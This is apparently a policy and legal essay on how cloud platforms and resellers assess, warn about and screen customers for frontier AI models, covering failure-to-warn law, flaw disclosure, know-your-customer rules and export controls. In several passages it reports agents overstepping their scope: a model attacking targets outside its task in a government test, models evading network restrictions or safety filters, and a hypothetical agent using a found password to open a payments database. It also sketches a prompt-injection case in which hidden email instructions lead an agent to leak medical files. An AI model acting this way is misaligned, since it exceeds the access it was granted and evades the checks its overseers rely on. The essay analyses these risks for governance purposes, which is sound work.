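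The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also published independent results on 28 September for a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, and did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported. Nobody was harmed, and customers don't get the model without its filters, but the result matters to a platform because it shows what could happen if the filters failed.

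Google could also see how other companies had sold the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would first offer it to a limited set of organizations, and Microsoft began with a limited access program. Amazon made it generally available on Bedrock on 8 September. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), customers could use it to build autonomous agents, software that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The institute's finding is most relevant to this kind of use.

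Google couldn't learn from the public documents about anything OpenAI had found but not published, or whether OpenAI's protections would work as well on Google's computers. A system card describes a model together with the filters, monitoring and account checks that the developer runs around it, and a cloud platform may replace some of these with its own. On Bedrock, for example, customers don't have to share their data with OpenAI, and AWS itself stores requests that its automated filters flag, according to HKU SPACE's copy of AWS's launch post, *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*. If a protection depends on OpenAI seeing the traffic, someone has to rebuild it on the platform and test it again. Google's engineers could do this, and may have done so.

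A diligent platform would therefore have asked OpenAI for its unpublished results on actions the model took without being asked, and for a list of every protection that operates outside the model. It would then have tested the complete service, including its own gateway, before offering it to customers. It wouldn't have needed to repeat OpenAI's cyber tests, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest risk rating and further testing could hardly have made the platform more cautious.

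Some conditions of sale follow from what was already public:

- **Start with a small group.** Google did this by making the preview invitation-only and barring production use.
- **Isolate the tests.** A ban on production use doesn't stop an agent from reaching the internet during an internal trial. Approved customers should run agents in a closed environment, and a person should approve any action that affects an outside system.
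- **Keep advanced cyber work separate.** Before the launch, OpenAI planned to give this access to a group of testers and then widen it through its Daybreak program. A platform shouldn't offer a looser route to the same capabilities.
- **Tie wider release to evidence.** The platform should move to general sale only after its own protections have passed their tests, and it should require OpenAI to report new findings promptly.

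Google already restricts access to some other powerful models. It offered Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, only to a select group of Google Cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that it restricts the cyber versions of its own Gemini 4 models to customers approved for defensive work. Google would struggle to justify weaker checks on a competitor's model that the competitor itself has rated Critical.

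Commercial pressure discourages platforms from investigating models before offering them. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has said that the platform welcomes any model popular with developers, according to KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. He mentioned only popularity, though Google may also apply safety criteria.

The investigation also has to continue after the announcement. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's system card on 22 September to add results from updated alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A platform that read the card only on launch day would have missed both. Google's release notes appear to list no general release of Astra up to 23 November. OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to the-geek.ru's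 *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If Google lists the new model, it can reuse what it learned about its own gateway, but it would need new answers from OpenAI about how the model behaves.

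## Telling customers about known risks

A platform that learns of a fault in a model, from the developer's documents or its own tests, has to decide whom to tell. Sellers generally don't have to volunteer everything a buyer might like to know, but they can be liable for failing to warn about a danger or for misleading the buyer with a careless or one-sided account.

### When silence becomes unlawful

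A claim for negligent failure to warn has the same elements as any other negligence claim. To decide when a supplier has a duty to warn, American courts often turn to section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law from 1965. Under section 388, a supplier is liable for physical harm if:

- it knew, or had reason to know, that the product was likely to be dangerous in the use it was supplied for;
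- it had no reason to believe that the users would realise this; and
- it didn't take reasonable care to inform them.

A distributor owes its customers a warning about known risks even if another company made the product. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2000) rejected a supplier's argument that it could leave the warnings to the manufacturer.

California also allows a strict liability claim, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016). The seller is liable if the risk was known or knowable, a warning was feasible and the lack of one caused the injury. This applies even if a prudent firm might also have given no warning.

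In the case of the policyholder who had the heart attack, Amazon would have had reason to know of the danger if its support desk had received complaints about conflicting policy documents. The insurer probably didn't realise the danger, and Amazon could easily have warned it by email. The policyholder would still have to prove causation, and a court might hesitate to apply section 388 to a hosted model because the section's drafters had movable physical things in mind.

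The insurer can't use section 388 to recover money it overpaid, since that isn't physical harm. It would instead sue for negligent misrepresentation. Under section 552 of the same Restatement, a firm is liable if it supplies false information in the course of its business to guide others in theirs, fails to take reasonable care, and causes financial loss to someone who justifiably relies on the information. If an Amazon sales engineer assured the insurer, without checking, that Claude handles conflicting policies well, the insurer would have most of the elements of a claim. Silence alone usually isn't enough. Some states also restrict the claim to firms in the business of supplying information, or to parties with a special relationship, which could rule out a claim against an ordinary seller.

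English law protects the buyer more. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller whose false statement led the buyer to sign must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A platform that copied the developer's claims without asking questions might have difficulty proving this.

Under section 551 of the Restatement, someone who tells a buyer part of the facts must add whatever is needed to stop that part from misleading, and must correct an earlier statement on learning that it is no longer true. In the English case *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor told the buyers of his practice that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed, about four months later, it was earning very little. The Court of Appeal let the buyers cancel because he hadn't told them. A platform's description of a model can go out of date in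 the same way when complaints start to arrive.

*LLM let you down?*, an article by the law firm CMS on what it calls AI mis-selling, gives other examples: playing down known limitations, leaving an obvious misunderstanding uncorrected, and recommending uses beyond a model's abilities. Software contracts often exclude liability for what the seller said before the sale, so CMS thinks buyers may have to prove fraud, because a contract can't exclude liability for it. A buyer must then show that the seller made a false statement, knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true, and intended the buyer to rely on it. The buyer must also have relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

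Few sellers write down a deliberate lie, so CMS expects buyers to argue that the seller *implied* something false. Investors in complex financial products have tried this argument, and it failed against Credit Suisse in a 2023 decision. The insurer could therefore try it too, but it is not a promising argument.

Regulators can act on misleading marketing without waiting for a buyer to sue. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Customers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, though some state laws give them a similar claim.

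### Relying on someone else to pass on the warning

William Webb, a warehouseman in California, handled asbestos cement pipe with no warning label between 1969 and 1979. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. One of the companies he sued, Special Electric, had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric earned a commission but never handled the asbestos, which went straight from a South African mine to Johns-Manville's plants. One of its brokers had claimed that crocidolite was "safer" than other kinds. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric.

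Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer that knew so much about asbestos. The Supreme Court of California accepted that a supplier can sometimes rely on an informed intermediary to warn people further down the chain, as comment n to section 388 allows. But the supplier has to prove two things:

1. It gave its immediate buyer an adequate warning, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
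2. It actually relied on the buyer to warn others, and this was reasonable given how grave the risk was, how likely the buyer was to pass the warning on, and how feasible it was to warn the users directly.

The court ruled that the evidence supported the jury's verdict and that the trial judge should not have overturned it. Utah's highest court also considers whether the reliance was reasonable in the circumstances, according to the American Law Institute.

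A manufacturer of ski bindings succeeded with this defence in an earlier California case. It had told a rental shop which boots didn't work with its bindings and how to treat those boots, and it had no effective way to reach individual skiers.

A decision on Justia that applies Maryland law describes the usual informed-intermediary case, in which A supplies a product to B, B exposes C to it, and C sues A. An AI chain may have five parties: Anthropic, Amazon, a reseller, the software company that builds the claims tool, and the people whose claims it handles. Each firm may be an informed intermediary for the firms above it.

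Anthropic can expect Amazon to understand a system card, but it is less clear whether it can expect Amazon to pass the contents on. The California court noted that an intermediary may withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive, and that a supplier can't ignore facts suggesting that the warning won't reach customers. A developer can easily check whether a platform has published the known faults on its website.

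Amazon can email a customer that has its own Amazon account or put a notice in the console, whereas Special Electric had no practical way to find a warehouse worker. If a reseller administers the accounts, Amazon may know only the reseller. Amazon can then more reasonably rely on the reseller to warn customers, if it has given the reseller a clear notice and the reseller has enough staff to forward it.

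The software company is usually best placed to protect the people whose claims the tool handles, who may not know that it uses Claude. The company can warn the insurer or build in a human check, but it has to know about the specific danger. Almost every programmer knows that models make things up, but that is different from knowing that a model invents a clause when two policies conflict. If a court treated that general knowledge as equivalent to knowing the specific danger, it would excuse nearly every failure to warn about an AI model.

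A reseller might object that it is only a broker. Special Electric argued that a mere broker isn't part of the chain of distribution for strict liability, and the court did not decide the question.

### What buyers can read about Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and the three big platforms sell it. The table compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) with the platforms' documentation: AWS's *Claude Opus 5*, Microsoft's *claude-opus-5* and Google Cloud's equivalent page. Google's page also links to a separate Model Garden card, which the table doesn't cover.

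| Item | Developer's system card | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google's platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions; confident answers when the model was unsure; slightly more invented facts than Opus 4.8 | None among the specifications and features | None | None |
| Test conditions | Mostly in-house tests of the final version with safeguards on; some outside testing, including by the UK AI Security Institute | None among the specifications and features | A general note that partners typically validate their own models | None |
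| Safeguards | Real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, and rapid responses to new ways around the safeguards | Abuse detection; Amazon's Guardrails filters on one of two connection points | None | None |
| Changes since release | In later documents about other models or all models | Earliest retirement date, on the European page | Two versions with different hosts and features | Earliest retirement date |

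The platforms are most informative about the parts they run themselves. Bedrock customers can see that Guardrails, Amazon's optional filters, don't work on one of the two connection points, so a programmer who switches to that one loses them. Anthropic's tests couldn't show this. Microsoft's customers can find out whether a version runs on Anthropic's computers or Microsoft's. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5, it plainly warned customers that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary if they opted into data retention.

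Buyers mostly depend on the developer's system card to learn about a model's own faults, and the platforms don't always direct them to it. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.5* links to that model's card in its opening description, but the corresponding description of Opus 5 has no link to its card. Microsoft refers customers to the system cards for guidance on Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. When it announced Fable 5, Microsoft introduced its account of the safeguards with "According to Anthropic". Customers can see whose claim it is, but the attribution wouldn't protect a platform that knew the claim was incomplete.

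Risk information published after a model's release is the hardest for customers to find. In the card for its later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic reports increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and refers to its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication, so the August report should include Opus 5. A company that bought Opus 5 in July would have little reason to open another model's card in September.

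The marketing raises the question of half-truths more directly. At the launch, AWS (2026) promised "dependable agents" that run overnight, "finding paths around obstacles". The obstacles an agent meets include network restrictions. Anthropic's monitoring had caught the model trying to get around these, and in rarer cases trying to access a service illegitimately, to finish the user's task.

Anthropic saw such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is rare, but agents make a lot of requests. If an insurer ran 50 agents overnight and each made 400 requests, it could expect two attempts in those 20,000 completions at Anthropic's upper limit. The insurer's real number could be much lower or somewhat higher, because Anthropic's figure comes from monitoring its own staff's use.

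A court would probably not treat AWS's notice as a half-truth. "Dependable" is vague sales language, the behaviour was rare, and anyone could read the card. Google's claim that the model handles complex tasks "with minimal oversight" is riskier because it amounts to advice about how closely to watch the model. A customer who followed it would drop the precaution that Anthropic's findings make advisable. Google could fix this by adding one sentence about those findings next to the claim.

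### Flaws that attackers could use

A detailed warning can cause harm. If a platform discovered a phrase that switched off a model's safeguards and emailed it to 50,000 customers, some of them would use it. Security researchers have long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure for such cases. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, gives them time, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.

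The practice needs some changes for AI models. One reason to publish an ordinary software flaw is that customers have to install the fix. With a hosted model, the developer or platform can often change the model or its filters for everyone, so customers don't need to know how the attack works. But a model's flaw may never have a complete fix. A developer can block one wording of an attack and find that another works a week later, perhaps on competitors' models too. That makes a fixed deadline for publishing the method harder to defend. Staying silent indefinitely is no better, because customers would keep relying on a safeguard the seller knew was weak.

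How much a platform or reseller should tell customers about a flaw depends on whom it endangers. If a stranger can hide instructions in an email and make an insurer's AI agent send out medical files, the insurer needs to know quickly. If a customer can use the flaw to get help building a weapon, the potential victims are other people, and most customers could do nothing useful with the details.

No law sets out a full sequence for intermediaries to follow, but the security practice suggests this one:

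| Who | What to tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, and the host if it is another firm | How to reproduce the flaw, with logs and affected versions | The same day, through a secure channel |
| Authorities | How serious it is, who is at risk and whether attacks have begun | By any legal deadline, or as soon as serious harm looks plausible |
| Exposed customers | What could happen, which setups are at risk and what to switch off, without the method | As soon as they can do something useful, and at once if attacks have begun |
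| Public | That the flaw existed, whom it affected and what fixed it; the method only if publishing it does more good than harm | After a fix, or at an agreed deadline |

Notices to customers leak, so the platform should write them assuming that attackers will read them. A notice such as "Disconnect agents from outside email until Friday" protects a customer such as an insurer and reveals only the general area of the problem.

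New buyers pose a harder problem because the platform may still be selling the model while keeping the flaw secret. If its product page promises strong protection against hidden instructions, each new customer relies on a statement the platform knows is misleading. The platform can fix this without revealing the flaw by removing the promise or pausing sales of the affected feature.

If the platform finds the flaw itself, as Amazon reportedly did with Claude Fable 5, it should agree with the developer on a date for telling customers. Otherwise the developer could delay indefinitely while the platform's customers remained exposed.

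### An agent that exceeds its authorized scope

Suppose the Dublin reseller sells an agent model to 40 businesses, 14 of which let it act on their own systems. One of those 14 businesses reports that an agent, told to sort a folder of claims, found a password in a file and used it to open the payments database. The reseller asks the other 13 to check their logs, and two of them find similar events. That makes three events in about 12,000 runs in November, or one in 4,000. Three events are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between one in 19,000 and one in 1,400, and customers may have missed others.

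The reseller has no duty to report this under the AI Act, because it sells only the bare model. But it now has actual knowledge of the danger, which makes claims for fraud or failure to warn much easier to prove. If it promises on its website that agents "stay within the permissions you set", it must correct that before the next sale. It also can't leave the warning to the cloud platform, which hasn't heard about the problem.

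The reseller should tell the developer and the platform that day, and write to the 14 exposed customers without waiting for a fix. It has little reason for secrecy, since the precautions don't help an attacker. The 26 businesses that use the model only to summarise text don't need an urgent notice, but the reseller should notify them before they start running agents.

A vague notice might read: "AI agents may occasionally behave in unexpected ways. Customers should monitor them carefully and remain responsible for their actions." An adequate one would be closer to this:

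> In November, customers reported three cases, out of about 12,000 runs, in which an agent used a password it had found in a file to open a system outside its task. There may be other cases that nobody noticed, and we don't yet know the cause. You are at risk if your agents can read files containing passwords or access keys. In all three cases, the instructions told the agent to stay within one folder, so instructions alone will not prevent this. Today, please remove passwords and keys from any files your agents can read, give each agent its own account with access only to the systems it needs, and require a person to approve any new login. Then please check your logs since 1 November for logins you can't explain, change any exposed passwords, and tell us what you find. We have told the developer and the cloud platform, and will write again by Friday. If you have built a product on this model,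 please send this notice to your customers and tell us when you have.

The first notice would be true of any agent and gives the customer nothing specific to do. The second describes the danger, the setups at risk, the limits of what the reseller knows, and steps an ordinary IT department can finish in a day. Asking for confirmation also helps the reseller if someone further down the chain later sues, because it would have evidence that it had reason to rely on the software companies to pass on the warning.

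The Future of Life Institute's model bill includes a similar standard. A model could be defective if anyone in the supply chain knew or should have known of a risk and failed to give warnings "reasonably adequate" for firms and users further down to avoid the harm. Courts would also consider whether someone had documented known limitations in a form that distributors and deployers can use. A 190-page system card might fail that test for a small reseller, even if it lists every fault. The bill keeps existing product liability doctrines, so a supplier could probably still rely on an informed intermediary.

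### Warnings that nobody reads

Many warnings go unread. CMS counts nearly 1,900 reported instances worldwide of AI-invented cases in legal proceedings, and says users seem to ignore or misunderstand the disclaimers about checking a model's answers. If some lawyers overlook such a disclaimer, a busy programmer at an insurer probably will too. Adding more warnings could make this worse. One reason the Supreme Court of California gives for not requiring warnings about obvious dangers is that people may start to disregard all warnings.

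This is a good argument for sending fewer warnings and showing them where customers make the relevant decision. A platform could show the notice about passwords when a customer gives an agent access to a folder. It could also require human approval for new logins unless the customer turned that off, which would protect customers who don't read the warnings.

Sellers can also use warnings to shift blame. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to pass liability down the chain, and a long list of risks can have a similar effect. The developer publishes the list, the platform links to it, and the customer has supposedly accepted every risk on it. American product liability law limits this tactic. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design, so a firm can still be liable for a danger it disclosed if it could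 have removed that danger at reasonable cost.

A reseller that can't change the model may only be able to warn its customers. If it sends the longer notice and a customer doesn't move its passwords, it is fair for that customer to bear more of the loss. The short notice shouldn't shift the loss in this way, because the customer would have to guess which of an agent's many possible faults to guard against.

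## Screening customers

A warning doesn't help when a customer wants to cause harm or will pass its access on to someone who does. An intermediary can protect other people from such a customer only by refusing the sale or limiting what it sells. Customer screening means checking who a customer is, who owns it and whether it may have access. Banks do this under anti-money-laundering laws and call it "know your customer", or KYC.

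A firm that sells access to a model has far fewer screening duties than a bank. American sanctions law forbids business with people and companies on the Treasury's blocked list, and the Treasury can fine a seller that didn't know whom it was dealing with. Export rules also restrict some customers and uses. But no general American rule requires Amazon or a reseller to verify the identity of everyone who buys access to Claude. Sellers do most of that screening because developers' terms or the platforms' policies require it.

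### From a name to an access level

Suppose the Dublin reseller receives an application from Harbour Risk, an invented company in Singapore that wants a model to search its own insurance software for security holes. A careful reseller would work through six steps.

The reseller first checks identity by looking up Harbour Risk in Singapore's company register, then confirming that the applicant exists and works there. In April 2026, Anthropic began a similar check for some new accounts, asking for a government identity document and a live selfie. The check should also confirm that a person or company is legally responsible for the account, because an AI agent might one day try to open one for itself.

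Checking ownership takes longer. The Treasury treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, and it applies that test at each level of ownership. Suppose a blocked parent company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of Harbour Risk. Harbour Risk is blocked too, but a reseller that multiplied the percentages would get 48% and clear it by mistake. Company registers often name only the direct owner, so the reseller may have to ask for a full ownership chart and turn down an applicant that won't supply one.

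The reseller then compares the company, its owners and its directors with the sanctions lists. It also checks where the users will be, because a company registered in Singapore may have its staff elsewhere. The reseller has to know what each list does. On its 1260H list, for example, the Pentagon names companies it accuses of links to China's military. According to 장's *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트에 오른 中 테크기업에 AI 모델 판매*, the 2026 list has 188 companies, and a listing shuts a company out of US government procurement but imposes no immediate sanctions. A match on that list is therefore a reason to ask questions, but a match on the Treasury's list normally ends the sale.

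The reseller should next ask what Harbour Risk will use the model for. "Security research" is too vague an answer, so the reseller should ask which systems the company will test, who owns them, which employees will use the model and whether anyone outside the company will have access. An applicant can lie, but specific answers are easier to check, and the reseller can compare written answers with later use.

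With those answers, the reseller can assign an access level. It might let Harbour Risk summarise documents straight away, but withhold a model with advanced cyber abilities until the company proves it owns the software it wants to test. When the evidence is incomplete, partial access is often better than a flat refusal.

The last step is to repeat the checks on a schedule and whenever the customer changes owners or asks for more access. If Harbour Risk passes in January and a blocked company buys it in March, the January result no longer applies.

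### Buyers of computing power and buyers of model access

Much of the research on KYC for AI concerns a different kind of customer, who rents chips to train a model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) starts from a gap in American export controls. The controls limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were.

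Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold based on how many computing operations a customer runs. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate this number without looking at a customer's data. Above the threshold, a provider would verify the customer's identity, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Department of Commerce would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved.

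Some opponents of a complete ban on Chinese customers pointed out that a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and switch it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. They also feared that a ban would cost American cloud companies business and push China to build its own alternatives.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the idea further and gave compute providers four roles. They compared these roles with the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to board some people. The last column of the table extends the roles to a firm that sells model access.

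| Role | Firm that rents out computing power | Firm that sells access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, training data and data centers from theft and attack | Protects the hosted model and customers' access keys |
| Record keeper | Records who used how much computing | Records who bought which model and who may resell it |
| Verifier | Checks identities, and whether customers' activities match what they reported | Checks identity, ownership and stated purpose |
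| Enforcer | Restricts customers or workloads that break the rules | Refuses, limits or suspends access |

Neither proposal covers the sale of Claude to our insurer. Egan and Heim left out the computing needed to run a finished model. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to ready-made models, though they noted that the four roles could still help governments that wanted to regulate those services. Both schemes therefore cover Amazon when it rents chips to Anthropic for training, but not when it sells Claude on Bedrock.

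Extending customer screening to model access isn't straightforward, because a compute threshold works badly there. Heim and colleagues were considering customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider that spends $100,000 investigating a customer who pays $50 million uses 0.2% of the revenue, but spending even $5 on a customer who pays $20 uses 25%.

How much a customer uses a model is also a poor guide to the danger. Someone seeking help with one attack on a hospital may send fewer requests than an insurer summarising a day's claims. For most risks, a seller of model access should decide how thoroughly to check a customer based on what the model can do and which features the customer wants. Distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, is an exception because it usually takes a very large number of requests.

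### The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for providers of "infrastructure as a service", which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described as remote access to servers, storage and networks. The providers would have had to run a customer identification program and report foreign customers' transactions that could result in training a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity.

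They would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identification programs, according to Crowell & Moring. Amazon couldn't have left the screening of our Dublin reseller's customers entirely to the reseller, at least when the reseller sold computing infrastructure. A firm that sold only a model's answers would have fitted the definition poorly. Commerce could have blocked certain customers or set conditions on their use of cloud services, as Wilson Sonsini explained.

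The proposal appears never to have become binding. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* page records no later step. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the tracker AGORA, describes the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy of the document from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

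A different rule now serves part of the same purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, announced it on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November. It is not a final version of the 2024 proposal, because the bureau placed it in the export regulations, whereas the proposal belonged to a separate set of rules on technology supply chains.

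A supplier of advanced chips now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing across linked sites and considers the customer's ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese.

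The rule also has a know-your-customer (KYC) component, which requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data center's customers include restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data center won't answer, Katten warns, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Suppliers therefore gain no advantage by not asking. Anyone already providing computing above the threshold to restricted companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license.

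Most sellers of model access will probably stay outside the rule, since few of their customers use close to 760 chips. But the rule also covers firms that use remote computing to train models for restricted companies or to supply models to them. An intermediary that rents a large block of chips abroad and serves a model to a Chinese group's subsidiaries should take legal advice, even if no single subsidiary buys much.

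The rule may also face a court challenge. Commerce had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this support suggested Commerce thought it needed a new statute.

### Negligent entrustment

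In 2012, Janet Delana called a Missouri gun shop and asked it not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold her daughter a pistol, and within about an hour the daughter shot and killed her father. Missouri's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that Delana could sue the shop for negligent entrustment.

Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a supplier is liable for physical harm if it supplies something to a person it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. The supplier is at fault for choosing to deal with that person, so a claim could arise even if a model has no defect and works exactly as its developer intended.

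The strongest claim against an intermediary would resemble Delana's. Suppose a security company shows the Dublin reseller that one of its customers used a model to break into a hospital's computers in May. The reseller renews the customer's access in June, and in July the customer shuts down a second hospital, where a patient dies. The patient's family could argue that the reseller had reason to know what its customer would do. If the customer had used a convincing false name and nobody had complained, the family would have almost no case.

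The doctrine may not cover hosted models at all, because section 390, like section 388, concerns physical things. Some courts also refuse to apply it to ordinary sales because a seller gives up control of the thing it sells. A platform would struggle to use this second argument, since it keeps control of the model and can refuse any new request.

Negligent entrustment gives an intermediary little reason to start screening. "Reason to know" covers conclusions that a sensible person would draw from facts they already have, but doesn't require anyone to look for more. Asking customers about their purpose can also create evidence for a later claim against the intermediary, as testing a model can. Ordinary negligence partly corrects this, because a claimant can argue that a careful seller of a model with dangerous cyber abilities would have asked. A legislature could correct it more fully by requiring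 a minimum check and protecting sellers that carry it out honestly.

### Levels of access

Developers already screen customers most strictly for access to models that are good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to an editor's note to Peri's *What Anthropic's Mythos means for identity security* (2026), Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities, had joined by May 2026 and was testing the model to strengthen its own security. OpenAI's Daybreak program and Google's limits on the cyber versions of Gemini 4 serve a similar purpose.

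These programs sort customers by trust and need. A company that defends widely used login software can do a lot of good with Mythos, and it has a public record that a reviewer can check. A three-person security firm may be just as honest but has less evidence to show a reviewer.

When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, the developer and the platform each hold part of the evidence needed for screening. The developer knows what the model can do and which uses would be dangerous, while the platform knows the customer's billing history, what other services it uses and perhaps who owns it. The developer could approve each customer and tell the platform to switch on access, or the platform could decide using the developer's criteria. Google's limited offer of Mythos Preview could have worked either way.

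Each firm may rely on the other to screen customers. Anthropic bars companies with Chinese owners, so Amazon might assume that Anthropic checks ownership. Anthropic might assume that Amazon does it, since Amazon opened the account. If a reseller administers the account, both might leave it to the reseller. The agreement between developer and platform should name the firm responsible for each of the six steps and the evidence it must keep. It should also let either firm refuse a customer, because a firm may learn something alarming even if it didn't carry out the check.

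Limiting a model to a short list of approved customers doesn't guarantee that only they can use it. Unauthorized people gained access to Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

### Sales to Singapore subsidiaries

On 10 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OODA Loop summarizes the article under its original headline, *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. All three parent companies were on the 1260H list. Both sellers confirmed the sales, which were legal, as The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026) explains. The US government hadn't generally banned sales of AI software to Chinese-owned companies, though it had restricted a few models and, as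 Fortune (2026) reported, had barred non-US individuals from Mythos in June.

The subsidiaries would have passed most of the six steps, because they were real companies in a permitted country and the 1260H list doesn't prohibit sales. Only the ownership check would have flagged them, but OpenAI knew that some of its customers had Chinese owners and allowed them anyway. Better identity checks would not have changed the outcome, so the gap was mainly in the policy on what to do about ownership.

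OpenAI defended its policy to the Financial Times, saying that it doesn't allow access from inside China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for distillation. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said. In June it had suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and told the US government. The suspensions could mean that OpenAI's approach worked, since it caught the problem, or that it should have treated the users' ownership as a warning from the start. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the users had extracted by then.

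Google also argued that geographical limits aren't enough against distillation because sophisticated attackers easily get around them, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). This is a fair objection to relying on a customer's address, but a less persuasive reason to ignore who the customer's owner is.

Anthropic has the strictest policy of the three. It bars Chinese companies and the foreign companies they own from its frontier models, but Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that the ban has proved hard to enforce. Anthropic told Congress it believed that Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If so, an ownership check would have examined the fake account holders instead of Alibaba. The ban stops Chinese-owned subsidiaries that apply under their own names, but stopping companies that hide their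 identity also requires strong identity checks.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, wants export controls to keep the most advanced models from Chinese companies regardless of where they log in. The November rule takes this approach to large amounts of computing by tracing a customer's ownership to its ultimate parent. Applying it to every model would be much harder, because a seller would have to trace the owners of thousands of small customers to find a few Chinese subsidiaries.

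### Customers behind another customer

Unauthorized relays cause a different failure, because the person using the model isn't the one who opened the account. Okta published a study of these services on 4 August 2026. One, called Poison Claude, had 881 registered users, of whom 872 were active. Another, Ecomagent, had fewer than 1,000 (nearly 970, according to The Hacker News). Okta found signs that both services got some of their access through accounts on large cloud platforms.

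The two relays together had about 1,850 users whom neither the developers nor the cloud platforms had screened. Even a perfect identity check on every account behind the relays would not have identified those users. A seller therefore has to ask whether a customer will give anyone else access. It also has to forbid resale without permission and require approved resellers to screen their own buyers.

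The counts are useful, but they come from the relays' own systems, which may count one person twice, and they don't show how much anyone used the models or for what. Many users may only have wanted a discount. Okta found advertisements for more than half a dozen services and thinks these are a fraction of the total. Chinese-language relays appear to be more numerous and much larger. Okta sells tools that protect companies from fake sign-ups, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious and its tools as the answer. It did pass its findings to Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud.

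### A hypothetical platform with 100,000 accounts

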